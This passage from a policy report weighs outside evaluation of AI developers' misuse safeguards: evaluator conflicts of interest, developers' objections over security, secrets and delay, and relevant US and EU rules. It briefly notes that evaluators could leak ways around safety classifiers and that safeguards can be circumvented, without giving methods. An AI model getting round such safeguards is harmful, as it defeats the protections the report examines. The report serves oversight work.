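- SaferAI helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third in its rating.
- According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.
- Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 other benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. One of Nvidia's models came last on resistance to hidden instructions, so there is no sign of favouritism there.
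- The Future of Life Institute gives credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither tells us whether a safeguard works.

The institute has started asking companies whether their evaluators have financial or governance ties to them or depend on them commercially. The answers should help readers decide which results to trust less, though the companies provide those answers themselves.

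### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about security. An evaluator with deep access could leak ways around the classifiers, and a dishonest one could use an unguarded model to plan an attack. Even the word probabilities that come with grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reply that a developer can offer much of this access through a controlled interface without handing over the model. On-site work also helps, because the developer doesn't have to send sensitive material over the internet. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

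Trade secrets are harder to protect because people remember what they see, and an evaluator may visit several competing developers. Other industries handle this with confidentiality agreements and waiting periods. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that an evaluator under strong restrictions could pose less risk than an employee who is free to join a competitor the next day.

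Each of these protections also weakens the evaluation in some way. A confidentiality agreement that protects a classifier's design can also hide its failures, so the right to describe redactions is very important. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and developers to have only a narrow right to redact. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are released. These clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would produce the same bias as publishing only the tests a developer passes.

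Delay is another drawback of outside testing. Engineers and lawyers have to prepare the access, and a longer test may hold up a release. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save some of that time. If evaluators were present continuously, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend, much of their work would no longer have to fit into the last weeks before a launch.

The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. Evaluators can share methods, and growing demand may bring more people into the field, but that will take years. Until then, anyone sent to examine a company's internal agents is unavailable to test its misuse safeguards.

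Developers may also fear what an evaluator will find. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, so a developer that volunteers for outside checks takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid. This is a good argument for making them compulsory for all developers.

### What developers have promised and what the law requires

Six technology companies signed the White House accord with President Trump in September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls" and that the November programme supports this commitment. Misuse safeguards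 presumably count as safety controls, but OpenAI started with other controls.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their mitigations. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with these requirements. An auditor might be able to do that without sending the model any harmful requests. The audit will probably reveal more about safeguards if the developer's framework is specific, and a developer with a vague framework could find it easier to pass.

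The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code's appendix on evaluations also covers whether safety mitigations work as planned and whether people can circumvent them, so of these arrangements, the code comes closest to requiring a test of resistance.

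| Arrangement | Binding? | Does it cover misuse safeguards? | Does it cover recovery? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | No | Not in the first phase | No test of how fast OpenAI repairs a user's bypass |
| White House accord | No | Probably, as "safety controls" | Not specifically |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Through the developer's own framework | Only if the framework includes it |
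| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | Yes, in evaluations | Through incident reports, mostly after the event |

Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives developers a reason to keep the commitments in their frameworks, but it may also discourage them from making as many.

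These rules may change again. In December 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development, which included a five-part proposal for legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. If lawmakers want audits to cover recovery, they could require developers to give auditors the start and end times of every serious bypass, along with the logs needed to verify those times.
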